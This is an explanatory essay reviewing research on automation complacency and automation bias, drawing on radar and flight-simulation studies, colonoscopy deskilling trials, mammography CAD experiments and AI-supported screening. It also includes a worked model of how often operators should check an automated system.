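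Managers work from the same incomplete record. If a tower appears to miss 1.3% of crossings, they can reasonably move staff elsewhere, give those who remain more screens and drop manual patrols that rarely find anything. Each of these decisions also removes a way of discovering misses, so the apparent miss rate will be even lower when managers consider the next cut.

Once staffing has changed, an operator's trust may hardly matter. Suppose an agent only watches camera feeds, looking at each in turn for 30 seconds, and a person crossing stays in view for five minutes. With ten feeds, the agent checks them all in five minutes and has a chance to see everyone. But some Border Patrol agents have dozens of feeds. With 40, a round takes 20 minutes, and the agent has a chance to see only about one person in four. Even an agent who completely distrusted the towers would have to depend on their silence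 most of the time.

Automation can also remove the informal cues that people use to check on a process. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff for a 1988 book, who used to judge how the boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire. After computerisation moved the work away from the boiler, the operator felt uncomfortable without those sights and smells. Someone hired later would never have learned to use such cues.

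People who stop practising a task may lose confidence in their ability to do it, and Lee and See report that operators with low self-confidence are more inclined to leave control to automation. The best-known evidence on whether lack of practice also makes people worse at the task comes from medicine.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen as it analyses the same video. When no mark appears, the doctor can take this as a sign that there are no polyps, or keep searching the image.

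*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examined how doctors' unaided detection changed after such software came into routine use. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

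The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detecting an adenoma after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so other differences between the patients may have gone unnoticed.

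The clinical importance of the drop is also uncertain. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change in either.

Every centre adopted the software at about the same time, so the study had no comparison group without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias and confounding.

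In comments to The Hospitalist, the researchers argued that a decline among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that the decline was greater at centres with higher initial detection rates. Chance could also produce this pattern, since a centre that had an unusually good first period would tend to do worse in the second.

Even if AI did cause the decline, a change in habits is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible mechanism, citing a study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software. Doctors who got used to searching less of the image might continue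 to do so on days without it.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

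Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, although improvement from experience over that time may have masked a loss.

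The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline in how many smaller ones the doctors found. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

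Timing may matter most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But an outage comes while people are still used to having the system, so the loss could still affect them. The Polish doctors also had the advantage of knowing when their software was off.

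## Complacency: poor monitoring or sensible use of attention

A doctor who searches less of the image while detection software is running may be getting careless, or may be saving effort for where it does more good. Accident investigators and researchers have called both complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation, which amounts to checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants. To apply that definition, a researcher must know roughly how much checking is enough.

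Many experiments use a simpler test. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 people without pilot training look for automation malfunctions in a flight simulation, and they define complacency as the inability to detect one. By that standard, anyone who misses a malfunction is complacent, whatever the reason, yet people also miss things when they have no automation to trust.

### Other reasons for missing an event

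The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how well people detect signals as they spend longer on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic measurements in 1948, after wartime concern about radar operators who missed submarines late in their watch. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps, and responded when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that. They had no automated help, so trust in a machine cannot explain the decline.

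People who do vigilance tasks report a substantial mental burden on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about perceived workload. Grier et al. (2003) cite this as evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that boredom and low arousal cause poor monitoring.

The decline over time may matter less outside the laboratory. In *Mission Impossible*, Leachman (2015) reports that Steve Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, observed airline pilots and found no steady decline over a long flight. The pilots missed things when other duties interrupted them, and their minds often wandered when nothing did. Casner and Schooler concluded that the monitoring task itself makes failure likely.

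The *low-prevalence effect* is a tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After later experiments, researchers attributed much of the effect to a shift in the decision cutoff, since people who hardly ever find a target come to need more evidence before they report one. Some of the misses may also be slips in responding, because Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their previous answer.

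An alerting system can make targets easier to miss for anyone who checks the feed while the system is silent. In the invented border tower example, crossings are about eight times rarer in silent periods than overall. An agent who looks at the feed only during those periods is searching for a very rare target and could easily overlook it, even if the agent doesn't trust the tower at all.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which an operator follows wrong advice, or an omission error, in which an operator fails to act because the system gave no alert. Omission errors overlap with complacency, but commission errors are easier to distinguish from it because they begin with the system's output.

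In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025), twenty people used an AI tool to diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant during alarm floods, when one fault sets off many alarms at once. When the tool gave wrong diagnoses, participants reported trusting it less but kept following its diagnoses. They also responded more slowly, so they may have had doubts without finding a better answer. This fits the earlier evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to how much people depend on a system.

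Researchers still distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work. It describes automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, which many other researchers would call complacency. It also attributes both to excessive trust, which is hard to reconcile with Chancey and Handley's finding that trust did not explain the effect of misses on reliance.

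### The experiment with three tasks

Most research on complacency goes back to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, across two experiments. In the main condition, participants had three tasks at once:

- **Tracking:** they used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target.
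- **Fuel management:** they switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level.
- **System monitoring:** they watched engine gauges for readings outside the normal range.

Participants did the first two tasks by hand. An automated routine did the third, detecting and correcting malfunctions, and participants had to step in whenever it failed.

The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed at 87.5% or 56.25% throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block, so the routine left two malfunctions for the participant to detect at the higher level and seven at the lower one.

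After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability detected only 33%. Even participants whose automation consistently missed nearly half of all malfunctions did badly, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Participants with constant reliability may have formed a view of the automation early on and stopped revising it, while those who saw its performance change had a reason to keep checking it.

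In the second experiment, some participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This result distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect. If participants had grown tired of watching, or had missed failures because they were rare, they should have done badly even without the other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency.

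Even the better routine in these experiments failed once every five minutes, far more often than any system that an airline or a hospital would buy. So in 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Many participants missed the failure when they also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This decline resembles a vigilance decrement, so complacency and loss of vigilance may add up in practice. An operator who is busy, has been on shift for hours and has never seen the system fail is the most likely to miss a failure.

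### Looking without noticing

In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre, where people were already looking. Twelve people did the same three tasks, and those with constant reliability still monitored poorly. They also did no better at tracking or fuel management than those with variable reliability, so giving the gauges less attention had not visibly helped them with the other tasks. With six people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

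*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains such results in terms of attention. Manual tasks compete with the automated one, and people shift attention towards the tasks that will suffer at once if neglected. A marker drifts off target within seconds, whereas the gauges usually need no action. On this account, someone can look straight at a gauge and fail to take in what it shows.

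In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional processes. In an alerting system, the overlap is almost complete. When an agent fails to look at a feed because the tower is silent, the missing check is complacency and its result is an omission error.

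*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of this decline in monitoring and the recovery that follows when the operator takes back control from time to time. A successful simulation shows that a simple learning process could produce the decline, but not that people were wrong to learn to check less.

### The case against blaming the operator

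Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator checked less often than an optimal observer would have. Operators with several tasks have to look away from each one some of the time, and even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss what happens in the meantime.

An operator who looks at a gauge every 30 seconds will see only one in three failures that last ten seconds, however conscientious they are. This happens to match the 33% detection rate that Parasuraman and colleagues found when the automation's reliability was constant. They did not record where participants looked or calculate how often they should have looked, so the detection rate alone cannot show that participants checked too little.

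Another part of the objection is that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design", as Moray and Inagaki warn in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The article also reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked back at accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, the most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", at 75%. A railway can learn little about what to change from such a broad category.

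### How often should an operator check?

We can calculate the best checking rate for a simple case in which an agent has to find out whether a tower is still working. Let c be the loss from making one check, r the number of failures per hour, L the loss for each hour that a failure goes undetected, and T the number of hours between checks.

1. The agent makes 1/T checks per hour, which cost c/T.
2. A failure can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next check reveals it.
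3. Failures begin r times per hour and each one costs L × T/2, so undetected failures cost rLT/2 per hour.
4. The total cost per hour is c/T + rLT/2. Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second.
5. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where −c/T² + rL/2 = 0.

Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2c / (rL))

This assumes that a check always reveals a failure, that a failure lasts until someone checks, and that a second failure rarely begins before the agent has found the first. At the best interval, the agent loses as much to checking as to failures, so an agent who loses much more to checking is checking too often.

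The table compares two towers. For both, a check costs 1 unit and an undetected failure costs 50 units per hour, but the second tower fails one-hundredth as often.

| | Less reliable tower | More reliable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour (r) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Best interval between checks | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Average time a failure goes undetected | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average loss per failure | 50 | 500 |
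| Failures in 10,000 hours | 100 | 1 |
| Undetected hours in 10,000 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Total cost per hour, including checks | 1 | 0.1 |

The better tower spends a tenth as many hours out of action without anyone knowing, and its total cost is a tenth as high. But each of its failures goes undetected ten times as long and does ten times as much damage. An investigator called in after its only failure might find that it had been out of action for most of a day without anyone looking at it. The agent would seem negligent despite having followed the best possible schedule.

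The square-root rule covers breakdowns, which last until someone finds them. A crossing that the tower misses may be over in minutes, so a look at the feed helps only if someone is in view at that moment. At the invented tower, each look is therefore worthwhile only if overlooking a crossing is at least 389 times as bad as the trouble of looking. Below that ratio, the best policy is never to look during silence. An agent who followed it would overlook all 24 crossings that the tower missed and still not be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard. But glancing at a camera feed takes much less effort than driving into the desert, so the ratio for a glance could well be above 389.

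### Do people check as an optimal observer would?

As Moray and Inagaki argue, operators can monitor well and still miss failures. A few studies have tried to answer the separate question of whether the people in the experiments monitored well.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability used a less efficient strategy than they could have, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, because the monitoring of people who are becoming complacent should get worse as they gain confidence in the system.

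Their conclusion depends on the penalties they assigned to each way of dividing attention. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas under the square-root rule it changes with the failure rate. The improvement over time also fits a mixed account, in which people check too little at first and gradually correct part of the error.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people several automated displays to monitor at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Under the square-root rule, someone should check the 70% display about 2.4 times as often as the 95% one if failures are equally serious on every display, because it fails six times as often and the square root of six is about 2.4. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention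 roughly equally, and they detected failures about equally well at all three reliability levels, so they seem to have judged the automation as a whole.

Dividing attention equally between displays is a poor strategy for people who know which one fails most, but it may be reasonable for those who have not yet worked that out. In the study by Foroughi and colleagues, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a high workload. The study provides evidence of inefficient monitoring, which includes checking one display too much as well as another too little.

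Bahner, Hüper and Manzey took a more direct approach in 2008. In their fault-finding task, they knew which readings a person needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, so they could count how many of those each participant opened. Participants generally checked fewer than they needed, although those who had encountered failures during training checked more. This measure does not depend on participants missing a failure. But it treats complete verification as the standard, and Moray and Inagaki could reply that verifying every diagnosis is wasteful when the aid is nearly always right.

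The 1997 experiment with the central display is harder for them to explain. Checking a gauge that is already in view takes very little effort, and as c falls, the best interval between checks gets shorter. Participants whose automation had constant reliability should therefore have caught many more failures than they did, unless taking in a reading requires considerable effort even after they look at it. Workload ratings from vigilance research suggest that it might.

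### Operators do not know the failure rate

The formula gives the optimal time between checks for someone who knows r. Operators have to estimate r, and they tend to underestimate it because many failures never come to light. An agent that learns of only one failure in ten, and takes this apparent rate to be the true one, will wait about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as long between checks as the true rate warrants. The total cost will then be about 74% above the minimum.

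Larger errors in the estimated rate cause larger losses. If the true rate is 0.01 per hour and the agent believes it is 0.0001, the agent will check every 20 hours when the best interval is 2. The total loss rises from 1 unit per hour to 5.05. An agent who made the opposite mistake would check the reliable tower every 2 hours and lose 0.505 units per hour instead of 0.1. Both mistakes multiply the loss by about five, but overconfidence adds ten times as much loss per hour.

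A long record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. An agent who had seen no failure in 1,000 hours could be reasonably confident only that r was below 0.003. To justify a rate as low as 0.0001, the agent would need 30,000 hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation, and would have to be sure of noticing any failure. A cautious agent who used the 0.003 figure after 1,000 hours would check about every 3.7 hours instead of every 20.

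So whether the agent is complacent or blameless depends on how the definition is read. Checking every 20 hours is not often enough given the tower's actual failure rate, but it may be the best policy given what the agent has been able to learn. In that case the remedy is better information about failures, and telling the agent to be more careful would do little.

The best interval between checks also depends on whose burdens and losses count. Checking takes agents' time and tires them, while the loss from an undetected failure falls mostly on other people. An agent who gave that loss a tenth of its proper weight would again wait 3.2 times as long as they should between checks. That agent would know the failure rate, and could fairly be called complacent in the ordinary, critical sense. An employer who left agents no time for checks would produce the same long intervals, however much the agents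 cared.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, suggested a similar distinction in a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses. She recommended that investigators stop using the word complacency and ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. In the formula, perception relates to the operator's estimate of r, and tolerance to the weight they give L compared with c.

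A near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015 illustrates the distinction. A track team had walked back from a work site while trains were running, without incident. They assumed they could safely do so again after lunch, and had a near miss. They all agreed that complacency was a factor. According to Innes-Jones, they had mainly misperceived the risk, because they took one uneventful walk as evidence that walking there was safe, when a single walk can be uneventful even if the risk is high.

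The formula also assumes that each undetected hour does the same harm as the last, but for someone stranded in desert heat, the tenth hour is far more dangerous than the first. If the harm from a failure grew with the square of its duration, the best interval would depend on the cube root of the failure rate. A tower that failed a hundred times less often would then justify an interval only about 4.6 times longer, rather than the ten times longer that the formula gives. An agency that expects harm to grow this way should let its agents relax their monitoring much less as equipment improves.

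### The same argument about AI

Recent papers have mostly applied these older findings to AI, with few new measurements of how people monitor it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns AI models that, when working on a specific task, leave out hazards they would otherwise report. The paper predicts that people will trust high-scoring AI too much and leave its silent omissions unchallenged. The 1993 experiment makes this plausible for busy users, but gives less reason to expect it of someone whose only job is to check the AI's output, because participants with a single task monitored well.

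*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes software for cybersecurity teams that would handle more items automatically when operators are overloaded. The paper acknowledges that this could teach operators to approve the software's decisions without thinking, and that complacency is strongest under this kind of load. As safeguards, it proposes recording everything the software handles alone and requiring operators to review a sample at intervals. The reviews are meant to expose operators to variable reliability, the condition in which people monitored best in the 1993 study.

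The design is still a proposal, and its central claim, that data about the operators' environment can predict when their reviewing will get worse, has not been tested. The parallel with the 1993 experiment is also loose. Participants in that experiment kept checking an automated routine that, for part of each session, failed several times every ten minutes. People reviewing good software would seldom find a failure, just as spot checks of a tower's silent periods would seldom find a miss.

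## Experiments in which the system wrongly says nothing

Most of the experiments on complacency used volunteers and simulated gauges. Medicine allows a more realistic test, with professionals doing their own work. Biopsies and later scans show which patients had cancer, so researchers can identify the cancers that an automated aid missed and compare how often doctors missed them with and without the aid.

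### Mammograms without a mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how film readers respond when a cancer has no mark. They started from a British trial in which 50 radiologists and other film readers examined 180 cases with and without a CAD tool called R2 ImageChecker. On average, the tool did not significantly change how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But it had failed on only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show how its failures affected the readers.

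The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers chosen because the tool handled them badly. It had left nine of the cancers unmarked and had marked only the wrong places in another 11. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the set with the tool's output and caught 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without the tool. Those readers caught 68%.

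| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers missed | 79% | 54% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place, missed | 47% | 34% |
| Correctly marked cancers missed | 19% | 10% |
| Unmarked healthy cases recalled | 6% | 12% |

The cases were hard. Six senior readers, who knew where each cancer was, helped the researchers conclude that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers missed 67% with the tool and 46% without it, so the difficulty of the cases does not explain the gap.

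Differences between the two groups of readers might explain part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, because the researchers could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, which should have favoured the group with the tool if anything. But that group also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, by nine points, although this difference could be due to chance. If those nine points came from the readers and not the tool, about 16 of the 25 points would still need explaining.

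One possible explanation is the readers' earlier experience with the tool. Each of the trial's case sets had included one or two unmarked cancers alongside 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so at least 75% of the unmarked cases were healthy (the tool's negative predictive value, or NPV). In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, which lowered the NPV to 67%. Nobody told the readers about the change, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought that the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

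*The message matters* summarises several later experiments in which people also missed more cancers when a CAD system failed to highlight them than when they had no CAD system.

### Looking less or judging differently

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly. Or they may notice something ambiguous and take the missing mark as reassurance that it is harmless, although the tool's designers meant the marks only to draw attention to suspicious areas. The instructions told readers to examine the films before looking at the tool's output, which might have encouraged a full search but would not have stopped them from changing their minds afterwards.

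The recall rates for unmarked cases give only a rough indication of whether the tool's silence reassured readers or led them to stop searching early, and they cannot settle the question. Treating each group as a single reader, we can estimate that readers with the tool distinguished cancers from healthy cases somewhat less well (d′ was about 0.75, against 1.07 without it). The main difference was that they needed more evidence before recalling anyone (the decision cutoff was about 1.18, against 0.64). This suggests reassurance, but readers who stopped searching early would also recall fewer women, both with and without cancer.

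Eye tracking provides better evidence. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from AuntMinnie, describes a study published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers' median miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. They also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods, which suggests that they searched less. The AI may still have reassured them, since a reader who has already decided that an image is normal has little reason to keep looking.

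*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms that included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives, far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see. The study appears to be the one described in *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. The ten readers in the abstract worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the misses.

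### Prescriptions and chest X-rays

The same problem occurs outside cancer screening. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each list of drugs included one that was clearly unsafe for the patient. For three patients the software gave a correct alert, for three it gave no alert about the unsafe drug, and for the other three the students knew they would get no alerts.

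Students missed 49.1% of the unsafe drugs when they worked without the software, 8.3% when it alerted them correctly, and 77.8% when it failed to alert them. They could have identified the unsafe drugs using a drug reference built into the system. The instructions warned that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told students always to check the reference. Neither longer drug lists nor interruptions significantly changed the effect.

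When the software missed a problem, however, it also gave a false alarm about a safe drug on the same list, and students wrongly left that drug out in 64.3% of cases. Some may have stopped looking because they assumed the software had found the only problem on the list. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of a miss and a false alarm, which could be larger than the effect of a miss alone.

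Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested an explicit all-clear. Six radiologists, all co-authors of the paper, read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first reading was without AI. For the other three, the radiologists believed they were seeing the output of real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen every result. The researchers labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". They left one radiologist out of the analysis for doubting the cover story.

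| | Missed, of the four cancers labelled normal |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% |

These four cancers were easy to see, since the radiologists almost never missed them without AI. The false all-clear therefore led them to miss cancers they would usually have caught. But five radiologists reading four X-rays make only 20 readings per condition, so the effect amounts to about four to seven misses instead of one or none.

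Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to be more reluctant to contradict the AI if its result would be kept on file, where a lawyer might later find the disagreement. The miss rate was 33.0% when the result would be kept and 26.7% when it would be deleted, a difference in the expected direction that could easily be due to chance. Evidence for the idea comes from the false alarms, where radiologists wrongly ordered a scan in 86.0% of cases when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted. No one in the experiment faced a real lawsuit, so the effect might be larger in practice.

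The box was associated with significantly fewer misses, even though it never appeared on these four cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it saved effort on the abnormal cases and left radiologists with more attention for the rest. But the condition with the box always came last, so the radiologists had already seen each X-ray three times.

A warning may help if it is strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments in which telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced their over-reliance on it. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier finding that instructions did not prevent automation bias.

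Designers can also make an AI withhold its answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making diagnoses. In cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were correct 63% of the time on their own, 53% with an AI that always answered, and 62% with one that withheld some answers. But withholding answers also led clinicians to miss more conditions. They may have relied on the AI's silence as a sign that no condition was present, though the designers intended it as a sign of uncertainty.

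### Which readers are helped and which are hindered

An average can hide effects that differ between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial in which the tool had seemed to make no difference. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They measured each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled.

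For the 44 less able readers, the tool raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they caught by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most able readers, it lowered the share of the 15 harder cancers they caught by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The gain was smaller in percentage points but applied to many more decisions. The 44 readers made nearly 2,000 decisions about easier cancers, so the tool led to about 32 more detections, while the six made about 90 decisions about harder cancers, so it led to about 13 fewer.

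Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after seeing the data, so the finding needs confirmation. Chance could also explain part of the drop, as with the best of the Polish colonoscopy centres. They doubt that chance mattered much, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to the share of cancers the reader caught. They also found no significant effect when they looked at correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, so the analysis does not establish that missing marks caused the drop.

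The tool was nevertheless poorly suited to hard cases. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but this tool tended to miss the same cancers the readers missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was always right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced ones went from 82.3% to 45.5%. This need not conflict with the British result. All of Dratsch's groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, whereas the six ablest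 British readers caught more of the harder cancers without the tool than their colleagues did (40% against 29%), so their detection rate had further to fall. A wrong suggestion is also a different kind of error from silence.

### Sharing an error is not the same as being misled

Some recent studies report only how often doctors followed an AI that was wrong. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. But the AI presumably did not cause all of those errors, because some readers would have missed the same abnormalities without it.

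*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 93 cases in which a pathologist using AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The diagnosis had already been wrong without AI in 81 of them, and it changed from right to wrong in only 12. Without this comparison, all 93 errors could have been blamed on the AI. The AI gave wrong diagnoses in these cases rather than staying silent, but studies of missed alerts need the same comparison.

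Doctors also often overrule an AI that has missed something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 52 cases in which the AI missed a fracture and most of the radiologists were right. The count includes only cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, so it does not show how often radiologists went along with the AI when it missed a fracture.

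In both the ultrasound study and the fracture study, readers agreed with each other more when they used AI. In the ultrasound study, agreement rose from 26% to 72%. Most of this increase probably came from better readings, since accuracy also rose considerably. But readers who rely on the same aid may also miss the same cases, and a second reader would then catch fewer of the cases the first one missed.

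### A screening programme that reads less

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest test of AI in breast screening, seems at first to contradict the experiments. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, as Lund University explains, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings. Only one radiologist therefore read each low-scoring mammogram, and that radiologist saw few or no marks.

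*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists may have overlooked an interval cancer, or it may not yet have been visible.

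| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result counts as "non-inferior", but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and the number of detected cancers rose by 29%.

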